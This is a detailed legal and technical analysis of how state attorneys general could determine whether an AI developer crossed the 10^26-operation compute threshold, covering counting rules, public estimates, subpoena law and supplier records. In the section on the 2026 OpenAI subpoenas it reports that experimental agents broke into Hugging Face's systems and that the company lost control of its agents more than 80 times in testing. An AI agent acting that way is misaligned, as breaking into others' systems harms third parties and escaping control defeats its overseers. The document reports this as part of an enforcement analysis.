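Recomputation, which repeats forward passes to save memory, is a closer call, and counting it could by itself put the hypothetical pretraining run above the threshold. The threshold's literal wording supports the state, which has a more direct textual argument here than for synthetic data because the chips perform this work during the original training run. The threshold's purpose supports the developer, which can argue that the state's reading would treat two identical models differently merely because one company's chips had less memory. The developer can also point out that the Commission and the industry both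 exclude recomputation.

### Building on another company's model

Some companies publish their models' weights for others to download and modify. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 0.5 × 10^25. Training the new model took 1.03 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company performed that many.

The words "the developer applies" clearly help the first company, which might otherwise become a frontier developer because strangers had fine-tuned its model. They help the second company less, because the clause refers to "a preceding foundation model" rather than the developer's own preceding model, and it includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. Curl thinks the statute seems to count the first company's computing toward the second company's total.

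That is a sound reading of "frontier model", but the state must also prove that the second company is a "frontier developer". In California and New York, that means a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing on the model to cross the threshold. The second company used only 0.5 × 10^25, so a court could find that it made a frontier model but is not a frontier developer. The state would have to argue that a company "uses" the earlier computing when it builds on the result, which is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. Illinois omits the "intends to use" language, so a developer there may have less text to rely on.

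Both readings have awkward consequences. On the state's reading, any large company could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning, however slightly, a base model that had already crossed the threshold. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and might technically qualify if it fine-tuned one for customer service. Alibaba had not disclosed how much computing it used for Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily tell whether Airbnb qualified. On the narrower reading, companies whose main business is AI products could adapt very capable open-weight models and avoid the law. Curl suggests counting all the computing but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would require changing the definition.

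The narrower reading could also let corporate groups avoid the threshold. The $500 million revenue test combines the revenue of affiliates, but the compute test has no such language. One subsidiary could pretrain a model with 8.4 × 10^25 operations and another could do the remaining work, and each could claim to be below the threshold. New York's law partly addresses this, because its definition of "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert. SB 53's own list of definitions does not define "person".

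SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed modified models more directly. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The second company's 0.5 × 10^25 operations would have fallen well short. SB 53 contains no such minimum. A state could argue that any amount now counts, while a developer could argue that the Legislature chose not to regulate companies that only modify someone else's model.

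The European Commission treats a model's total training compute and responsibility for the model as separate questions. Compute behind reused weights counts toward the total, but a company that modifies another's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a base model of 9.8 × 10^25, a third is about 3.3 × 10^25, far more than the second company's 5 × 10^24. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure and the base model is in the EU's systemic-risk category, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the company would be responsible. No state law contains a one-third rule, so an American court could borrow it only by analogy.

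### Guidance from state agencies

In December 2025, Curl urged state officials to resolve ambiguities like these before the new laws took effect. It is unclear whether any agency in California or New York has since published an interpretation of the counting clause. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations, and legislators dropped a proposal to let the attorney general make adjustments by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

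New York has more room to act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. A New York rule on synthetic data would not bind a California court, so the hypothetical developer could be above the threshold in New York and below it in California under the same statutory wording.

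## What can public information show?

Arguments about what the law counts matter only once someone suspects that a silent developer is near the threshold. Before issuing a subpoena, an attorney general has the same clues as any outsider: the figures a developer publishes, its executives' remarks, and the price, speed and test scores of its models. Few of these are direct evidence of training compute. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that no developer has reported the training compute of any of the leading models charted by Our World in Data. Outsiders lack even a crude estimate for almost all of the past year's leading models.

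### Figures and remarks from the developer

Published parameter and token counts are the best public evidence, because anyone can put them into the standard formula. Either number is useful on its own. Suppose the hypothetical developer announces that its model has 350 billion active parameters but says nothing about its data. Dividing 10^26 by six times the parameter count gives about 48 trillion tokens, the amount at which pretraining alone would reach the threshold. If an engineer at the company later mentions 50 trillion tokens at a conference, the implied total is 1.05 × 10^26, and the attorney general has a specific reason to ask questions.

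Remarks about cost are much vaguer. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that, Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom and is right at the threshold.

Executives also often mention the size of their clusters, but that alone does not show how much computing a training run used. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Small experiments probably do not count toward a model's total. Cluster size becomes useful when someone also discloses how long the run lasted and how much of the cluster it used. xAI and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said enough about the Grok models for Epoch AI to estimate training compute from training time and available hardware. Epoch AI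 estimated Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and labeled the figure "high-precision."

Public clues can point to both sides of the threshold, as they do for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. A page of technical notes, *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the training run needed more computing than one cluster could supply and that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump." Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Ten times that is 2.1 × 10^26, about twice the threshold, but Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is only 6.4 × 10^25. Tootoonchian's remark does not specify what was supposed to grow tenfold. If he meant performance, better methods could have supplied part of the gain without extra operations.

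### Speed and price

To write each token, a model's chips must read its active parameters from memory. On the same hardware, a model with more active parameters therefore tends to answer more slowly and cost more to run, so outsiders can roughly estimate a model's size from its speed or price. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 and 10 times as much as for GPT-4o. The page *GPT 4.5* suggests that the difference probably reflects the model's size.

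Those ratios are not reliable estimates of the ratio of training compute. Epoch AI's rough estimates of training compute for the two models differ by a factor of only 1.7. A company can also make a large model faster by spreading it over more chips or storing its weights in fewer bits, and it can set whatever price it likes. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's response times, it found that OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens while Anthropic charges a flat rate, and it warned that prices do not necessarily reflect the cost of running a model. Prices also go out of date quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

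Even a perfect estimate of a model's size would supply only one of the two numbers in the formula, but it can help rule a model out. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold in pretraining, more than ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. An attorney general who suspected such a model of crossing the threshold would do better to ask about reinforcement learning than about pretraining.

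### Estimates from test scores

When a developer discloses too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from its model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute used to train the developer's model and takes the median of the estimates.

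The method was tested by hiding the known figure for one model or family at a time and trying to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate was nearly twice the true figure for Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and about a third too low for the largest Llama 3 model. According to Ritchie, Epoch's indirect estimates of all kinds can be off by as much as a factor of 30.

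The table shows how large an error it would take to move some of Epoch AI's estimates across the threshold.

| Model | Estimated operations | Confidence label | Error that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Factor of 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Factor of 1.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Factor of 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | 5.2 × 10^25 | High-precision | Factor of 1.9 |
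| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative | Factor of 2.0 |

Only the Grok-3 estimate is well above the threshold. Epoch AI thinks the true figure for Claude Opus 4 is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it could be above or below the threshold.

That list includes 33 models at or above 10^25 and stops around the middle of 2025. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have figures above 10^26 on it. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. The true number of models above the threshold is almost certainly higher. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, counting only notable models whose compute outsiders could estimate. Developers have since disclosed too little for outsiders to check that projection.

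The benchmark method will not fill the gap, because Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models, which now include most leading models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The extra computing they use for each answer raises their scores without adding to their training compute.

### A newer model with less compute

For years, an investigator could safely have assumed that each OpenAI flagship took more compute than the last. Each GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that to continue the trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining, ten times the state threshold.

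Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training. If the 6.4 × 10^25 estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, both models fall below the threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish that.

The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A state that inferred training compute from a company's budget could therefore be wrong even about whether it rose or fell.

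### Why capability is weaker evidence than it was

Lawmakers chose compute as a stand-in for capability, but a model's capability becomes weaker evidence of a large training run every year because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this efficiency gain, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. One of them, from Epoch AI, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a model needed 10^26 operations in late 2024, an equally capable one would need about 1.25 × 10^25 in late 2026. An expert who relied on the older model's figures would overstate the newer one's compute by a factor of eight, and the developer's lawyers would point out the error.

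Individual companies can be well ahead of the average. In September 2026 the AI startup Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the operations (Magic, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). Much of the general improvement comes from better training data, which outsiders rarely see. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold, so the exact ratio may not hold for frontier models.

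Poor scores do not clear a developer either, since the operations in a wasteful run count in full.

Pretraining loss might seem a better guide than test scores. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's losses for 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to those losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

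The record plots loss against dates, so it cannot establish that OpenAI suddenly began using far more compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) said he would still love to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), offers a plausible explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and scaled up on computing capacity it had not been fully using. If so, the drop in loss comes partly from more operations and partly from better methods, in unknown proportions.

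The flat part of the curve also makes it hard to infer compute from capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar pretraining loss, so Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. The same post mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, but its author doubts it. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

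Reinforcement learning counts under the state laws, but a score of 149 does not show how many operations it took. Loss does not show this either, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in publishing his company's own curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The pattern is not unique to OpenAI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier.

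### Who could plausibly dispute coverage?

A developer that publishes a safety framework under SB 53 has in effect accepted that it is covered, since only large frontier developers must publish one. An investigator should check that the document cites the law, because companies can publish safety policies voluntarily. A company that accepts coverage can still dispute whether a smaller model crossed the compute threshold.

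The harder cases probably involve companies somewhat behind the leaders. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and Grok-3 was already well past 10^26 in early 2025. A company whose largest run is a fifth the size of Grok 4's would be almost exactly at the threshold. If it belongs to a big technology group, it could easily exceed the $500 million revenue line and still have a credible argument that its compute was below the threshold.

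When a company builds on another developer's open-weight model, the base model's parameter and token counts may be public, so the total training compute could be easy to estimate. The dispute would instead be over whether the company must count operations that the other developer performed.

A company with a large video generator could contest both how much compute was used to train the model and whether it is a foundation model. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 each took more than 10^25 operations, but it gives no figure for any of them. A model that only makes video may also fall outside the state definitions of a foundation model. Specialized models in other fields are less likely to raise these issues, since Epoch's search found none above 10^25 operations in audio, biology or game-playing.

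Some developers disclose almost nothing. A state can infer little from this, because even the leading developers rarely publish their compute figures. It would need another reason to single one out, such as a remark about an unusually large training run.

### Using the clues

An attorney general needs far less evidence to open an inquiry than to prove that a model crossed the threshold. A credible estimate of 8 × 10^25 with a twofold margin of error is a good reason to ask questions, but it could not support a penalty case on its own.

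The state can also use the gaps in an estimate to decide what to ask for. If the hypothetical developer has published its parameter count, the state needs the number of tokens processed at every stage of training. If an executive has described the cluster, the state needs the dates of the run, the number format, and the share of the chips used. General questions about "training compute" would let the company choose a definition that leaves out, for example, compute used for synthetic data.

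Old public statements become more useful once the company has answered the state's questions, because the state can compare them with the answers. Suppose the company says that it ran 25,000 H100 chips for 120 days at 33 percent utilization, for about 8.5 × 10^25 operations, but its chief executive once told investors that training took five months. At the same utilization, 150 days would give 1.06 × 10^26 operations. The chief executive may have been including preliminary tests, which probably don't count toward the threshold, or post-training, which does. The state can ask the company to account for the other 30 days.

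## What records can a state compel from the developer?

The developer already has almost every number in dispute, including how many parameters its model uses, how many tokens the model processed and how heavily the developer used its chips. An attorney general can demand those records before filing a lawsuit by issuing an investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand. General statutes much older than the AI laws grant this power. No reported case applies it to training compute, so a state would have to argue by analogy from disputes over subjects such as wages, salt and concrete blocks.

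### The power in each state

In California, the head of any state department can investigate subjects within that department's jurisdiction. The attorney general heads the Department of Justice and is the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53, so compliance with SB 53 should fall within that department's jurisdiction. Justia's *California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (2007) has the full text of the law (sections 11180 to 11191). The two most important sections appear unchanged in Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181* and Counsel Stack's *California § 11187* (2026).

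These sections let the attorney general subpoena documents, take testimony and send interrogatories, which are written questions. A company subpoenaed for testimony must send the people best qualified to speak about the listed subjects. Interrogatories are especially useful here because SB 53 does not require a developer to add up its operations, and a demand for documents normally covers only those that already exist. In an interrogatory, the attorney general can ask the company for its parameter count and an explanation of how it counted.

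If the company refuses, the attorney general must petition a superior court, which orders the company to explain its refusal. If the court then orders the company to comply and it disobeys, it is in contempt. Until the court rules, refusing costs the company only legal fees.

New York's attorney general relies mainly on section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The definition of "repeated" in Justia's *NY Exec L § 63* (2025) includes conduct that affects more than one person, so a single unpublished report could count. With the governor's approval, the attorney general can also open a wider inquiry into public safety. Ignoring a subpoena in that inquiry without reasonable cause is a misdemeanor.

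Until the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, a New York subpoena about compute must be based on another law, such as the state's ban on deceptive business practices. In December 2025, Governor Hochul signed a statute that extended the attorney general's authority to unfair and abusive practices, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act*.

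Of the three states, Illinois has the least certain power to compel records. Its nearest equivalent is the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act, which lets the attorney general demand documents and sworn answers about practices it forbids. Failing to publish a safety document is not obviously one of them. The attorney general could argue that the right to sue under the Illinois Act implies a right to investigate, but it would be safer to base the demand on a possible deception, such as a public claim that a model used less compute than it did.

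### Asking about coverage before proving it

Since the 1940s, courts have rejected the argument that a company can refuse a subpoena because the law being enforced does not cover it. A developer that considers itself below the threshold would probably make the same argument. *Gone Fishing*, Calero's 2020 guide for California's public lawyers, describes the leading case, *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). A newspaper publisher claimed that the federal wage law did not cover it and that a court had to settle that question before enforcing the Labor Department's subpoenas. The US Supreme Court enforced them anyway. It compared the department to a grand jury, which may investigate whether the law covers someone as well as whether that person broke it.

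Four years later, in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, the Court reduced the constitutional requirements to three. The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The California Supreme Court adopted the same test in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), which arose from an antitrust investigation of concrete-block makers. The court added that the attorney general need not file charges first, and may investigate on mere suspicion or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

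A well-drafted subpoena for compute records should pass this test easily. SB 53 provides the authority, the state can name the model and list the records it wants, and the operation count is an element of any penalty case.

A narrow exception applies when the agency's jurisdiction is "plainly lacking". Calero gives the example of a federal appeals court that refused to enforce a subpoena against a tribal housing authority because enforcement would have intruded on the tribe's sovereignty. The court distinguished that claim from a factual dispute about whether the law covers a party, which has to wait until the government sues. A dispute over whether a developer used 8.4 × 10^25 or 1.03 × 10^26 operations is clearly a factual dispute of this kind.

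New York requires slightly more. The attorney general must show authority, relevance and "some factual basis" for the investigation, according to *Matter of People v Lab Worq, LLC* (2023), a decision by New York's trial-level Supreme Court about a COVID-19 testing company. The attorney general doesn't need probable cause, and the court presumes good faith. A chief executive's remark that training took five months, or a credible outside estimate near the threshold, should be a sufficient factual basis.

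Once the state has met that test, the recipient has few grounds to resist. Tyson Foods lost in the New York Appellate Division's *Matter of People v Tyson Foods, Inc* (2023) because it could not show that the documents were "utterly irrelevant" or that the inquiry was obviously futile. New York courts have even upheld a subpoena to a company that insisted it was the wrong company.

### The records that would settle the number

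No single document is likely to be enough, because each record supplies only some of the inputs and has its own weakness.

| Record | What it proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run configuration (the settings that start a training job) | Active parameters, tokens per step, number format, any recomputation | May describe a planned run that the company later changed |
| Token counts for each stage | The other input to the standard formula | The size of a data set is not the number of tokens processed |
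| Job-scheduler logs | Which chips worked on which job, and for how long | Job names can be vague |
| Utilization and step-time logs | How fast the chips actually worked | The percentage may depend on the claimed parameter count |
| Checkpoint metadata | How far the run got, when, and from which earlier model it started | Step counters sometimes restart at zero |
| Generation logs | Operations used for synthetic data and for attempts in reinforcement learning | A court may not count all of them |
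| Compute budgets and board papers | What the company planned, and who approved it | Actual use may differ from the plan |
| Internal memos on the threshold | How the company counted, and what it left out | Lawyers may have written them |

A good place to start is with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Engineers usually store each one with a date and a step number, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Suppose the configuration shows that the hypothetical developer's 350-billion-parameter model processed 16 million tokens at every step. The 40 trillion tokens that the company claims would then take 2.5 million steps. If the final pretraining checkpoint is from step 3.1 million, the company processed about 49.6 trillion tokens, and pretraining alone took 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The state can work this out without the weights or the training text, but it needs the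 full schedule of tokens per step, because developers often change that number partway through a run.

Scheduler logs show whether all 25,000 chips worked on this model for 120 days. They distinguish the run from experiments and other models' training, and they would explain the extra 30 days in the chief executive's remark.

Budgets and board papers can be useful evidence even if a run used less computing than planned, because the California and New York definitions also cover a developer that starts a run and "intends to use" enough computing. If the board approved a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the engineers stopped at 8.4 × 10^25, the approval could support a charge that the company failed to publish a required safety framework, although the final count would not. In Illinois, the same papers would mainly help check the logs.

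A memo about staying below the threshold is useful to the state if it shows how the company calculated its total. If the company arrived at 9.5 × 10^25 operations by leaving out reinforcement learning, the state can use the omission to argue that the true total crossed the threshold. The memo's existence doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a company may lawfully stop at 9.5 × 10^25.

### A model request

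The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation* (2026), a published subpoena to OpenAI, is a useful template for a subpoena's instructions. It covers everything in the company's possession, custody or control and forbids the company to destroy relevant documents. The company must also list whatever it withholds as privileged and provide a sworn statement of compliance. The ban on destroying documents is particularly important when investigating compute use, because none of the AI laws requires a developer to keep its training logs.

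Alabama's requests are a worse template, since many demand all documents "relating to" a subject. For most of the compute records, a state can instead request documents *sufficient to show* a number. Such a request is quicker to answer and easier to defend in court. In the short sample below, "the Model" includes every earlier model whose weights went into it, and the reason for each item follows in italics.

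1. Produce documents sufficient to show the Model's total and active parameters, the number format in which it trained, and any recomputation. *These determine how many operations each token took.*
2. For each stage of training, produce documents sufficient to show the tokens processed (counting repeats), the number of steps and the tokens per step. *The state can multiply the last two figures to check the first.*
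3. Produce the scheduler records for every job that trained the Model, with the type and number of chips, start and end times, and restarts. *These give chip-hours without relying on the parameter count.*
4. Produce utilization and step-time records for those jobs, with the formula behind any percentage. *Without the formula, the state can't tell a measurement from a calculation.*
5. List every checkpoint of the Model with its date, its step number and the checkpoint from which it started. *The list shows whether the company reused an abandoned run or another developer's model.*
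6. Produce documents sufficient to show the tokens that any model generated for the Model's training, the model that generated them, and the share that the company kept. *The state can then calculate the total with and without synthetic data.*
7. Produce every budget, forecast or board paper that gives planned compute for the Model. *These show intent.*
8. Produce every estimate of the Model's training compute, including any that the company prepared for European regulators, and every document about whether the Model exceeded 10^26 operations. *Earlier estimates are hard to disown.*
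9. State in writing the number of operations for each stage, and explain any difference from the company's public statements. *A sworn answer commits the company to one account.*

Because the request asks for each stage separately, the company can answer it without conceding that the law counts synthetic data.

A state should also ask for logs in their original, machine-readable form. Alabama's standard instructions call for page images, which suit letters and memos but would make millions of log entries almost useless. The state should not accept a summary instead. In *Lab Worq*, the testing company had answered some demands with written statements and "curated spreadsheets", and the court ordered it to hand over the underlying documents and let the attorney general do the calculations.

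### The 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI

State attorneys general sent OpenAI at least three subpoenas between June and September 2026. None is known to cover training compute, but they are the best recent evidence of how a large developer responds to a state subpoena.

A coalition of attorneys general sent OpenAI a demand for records in June. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) puts their number at 42. Hoodline's *New York Legal Blitz Puts San Francisco’s OpenAI on the Hot Seat* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report, says that New York led the coalition and that the demand covered slides, metrics, internal notes and memos. The investigation concerned the safety of ChatGPT's users and the handling of their data. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", according to Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible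 user harm* (2026).

The later subpoenas followed an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general warned OpenAI in a letter that losing records could bring court sanctions. Alabama issued its subpoena on 20 August and gave the company until 14 September, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the investigation as an inquiry into missing oversight and safeguards.

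None of Alabama's 16 requests mentions compute. Request 7 covers all materials relating to the unreleased model in the incident, which, read literally, would include its training logs. But a demand that broad invites an objection, and a company could spend months responding without producing a token count.

California served its subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). About seven weeks later, the state sued OpenAI over the incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation and answered the subpoenas with only a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders.

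*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement OpenAI gave CNBC in response to the suit. The company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organizations. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The quoted passages do not directly address the complaint about the subpoenas.

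No court has ruled on the allegation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) and Smalley both take it from the complaint, so neither confirms it independently. According to the complaint, OpenAI had also told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This complicates the allegation, because the company had evidently given the state at least one important number, though the state alleges that it withheld the records behind it. A developer could similarly report a compute total of 8.4 × 10^25 operations without providing the records needed to check it.

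California could sue over the Hugging Face incident without full answers because much of what happened was already public. Few developers publish enough to calculate their compute, so a state that met the same resistance when investigating training compute might be unable to sue until a court enforced its subpoena.

Enforcement can be slow. In *Lab Worq*, New York issued its subpoena in February 2022, wrote to the company about gaps in its answers that April, went to court in December, and got its order in July 2023, almost 17 months after the subpoena. Tyson Foods' unsuccessful appeal alone took more than seven months. A court can award at most $50 in costs for disobeying a subpoena like the one in *Lab Worq*.

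*Brovelli* shows that a state can lose a contempt order if it doesn't give proper notice. The trial court had fined the concrete-block company $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents. The California Supreme Court annulled the contempt order because the state had delivered its papers to a sales manager and an office manager without the notice that the law required.

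### The developer's objections

Parameter counts and training methods are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. Their secrecy justifies controls on what the state does with the records, but it usually doesn't entitle the developer to withhold them. A California official who wrongly discloses confidential business information from a subpoena commits a misdemeanor. The state's attorney general may share that information with prosecutors in New York or Illinois only if they agree to keep it confidential, and courts can add protective orders. The state may still present the evidence at trial, but the company could ask the judge to seal the figures.

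A developer cannot use the RAISE Act's trade-secret clause to redact its answers to a subpoena. In the New York State Senate's text, the clause applies to documents that the developer publishes under the act.

**Burden.** Calero explains that a company objecting to a request as too burdensome must show with evidence that complying would seriously disrupt its normal operations. Pointing to the cost or length of the request is not enough, and a company that never tried to negotiate a narrower one may lose the objection. A developer would have a fair objection to producing raw hardware logs, because one utilization reading per chip per minute would come to about 4.3 billion readings for the hypothetical run. The state could accept hourly averages at first, along with a sample of the raw data to check them against.

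The age of the records is a weaker objection. In one federal case that Calero discusses, the court let an agency demand records from two years before the earliest conduct for which the company might be liable, because those records were relevant to later conduct. By the same reasoning, California could ask about training in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, if the model came out in 2026.

New York courts narrow demands that go beyond the subject of the investigation. In *Lab Worq*, the court limited a request about the company's whole corporate structure to the affiliates involved in COVID-19 testing in New York. A state that wants records about a developer's affiliates should explain that it needs them for the revenue test, or because a subsidiary did some of the training.

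**Privilege.** A corporation cannot refuse to produce its records by invoking the right against self-incrimination, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Brovelli*. Attorney-client privilege is a more serious obstacle. If the developer's lawyers wrote a memo advising whether the law covered the company, the state will probably never see it. But the privilege protects communications, not the facts in them, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer's token count does not become privileged because the engineer emailed it to the legal department. A company could still have its lawyers direct all its compute accounting to try to shield it, so a state has good reason to concentrate on automatically generated logs.

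California can demand documents from any company that does business in the state, wherever it is headquartered. For other companies, it must use the slower procedures for out-of-state witnesses. The Next Web pointed out that none of Alabama's requests mentions Alabama or its residents, and considered this the obvious ground for a challenge. New York can avoid the problem by stating in its subpoena that people use the model in New York, which it must also prove to win its case.

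A developer might also argue that federal law preempts the state act. A company made a similar argument against a California investigation into natural gas in *Younger v. Jensen* (1980), but the state's supreme court enforced the subpoena. As Calero notes, the court accepted that the attorney general might use the results to cooperate with federal authorities or recommend legislation, as well as to find violations.

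A state statute cannot keep a constitutional claim out of federal court, even though California's code says that a court must decide objections "exclusively" in the state's own enforcement case. First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a faith-based network of pregnancy centers, sued in federal court when New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed records that would identify its donors. The lower courts dismissed the suit as premature. In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that it could proceed, because the demand for donors' names injured the group's First Amendment right of association enough for it to sue. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

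*First Choice* makes it easier to challenge a state subpoena early, but a developer would have trouble using it to resist a request for compute records. Scheduler logs and token counts do not identify donors or members, so nobody would stop supporting the company because the state had seen them. The developer would need to show a different constitutional injury, such as evidence that the attorney general was punishing it for its political speech. A demand like Alabama's for the name of every employee who ever raised a safety concern is closer to the facts of *First Choice*, but a state that only wants to count operations does not need those names.

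## What can cloud, chip and electricity records show?

The companies that supply a developer with chips, electricity and data-center space keep their own records. A state can use them to check the developer's answers, or to begin investigating when the developer won't answer. Nearly all of these records show how much computing the developer could have done, but little about what it did.

If the hypothetical developer rented its 25,000 H100 chips for a full year, the bill would cover 219 million GPU-hours. At 40 percent utilization, the hardware formula converts that to about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, or three times the threshold. But the pretraining run used only 72 million of those GPU-hours, and the rest went to post-training, experiments, other models and serving customers. The bill therefore proves only that the developer had the opportunity to cross the threshold.

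| Record | Who holds it | What it measures | How directly it bears on one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract or bill | Cloud provider, developer | Chips reserved, hours and price | Sets a ceiling for all work together |
| Cloud usage data | Cloud provider | Activity on the rented chips | Most direct, but may cover only part of the run |
| Chip purchase and delivery records | Chipmaker, server maker, buyer | Number, type and arrival date of chips | Sets a ceiling and an earliest start date |
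| Export-control paperwork | Exporter, US Commerce Department | Chips sent abroad and their stated user | The same, for training outside the country |
| Data-center lease | Landlord, tenant | Space and power reserved | Weak |
| Electricity records | Utility, site operator | Energy that a whole site used | Shows a busy site, rarely the reason |
| Permits and satellite images | Local agencies, imaging companies | Planned power, buildings and cooling | Weak |
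| Securities filings | Anyone | Spending by the whole company | Weak |

### How companies divide their computing

The best-studied case is OpenAI in 2024. The company spent roughly $5 billion on research computing that year, but Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. Serving its products cost another $1.8 billion.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before listing in Hong Kong. They estimated the number of operations used to train each company's models, converted it into dollars, and divided the result by the company's research computing bill. Final runs came to 9.6 percent of the bill at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. These estimates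 have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, one of which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

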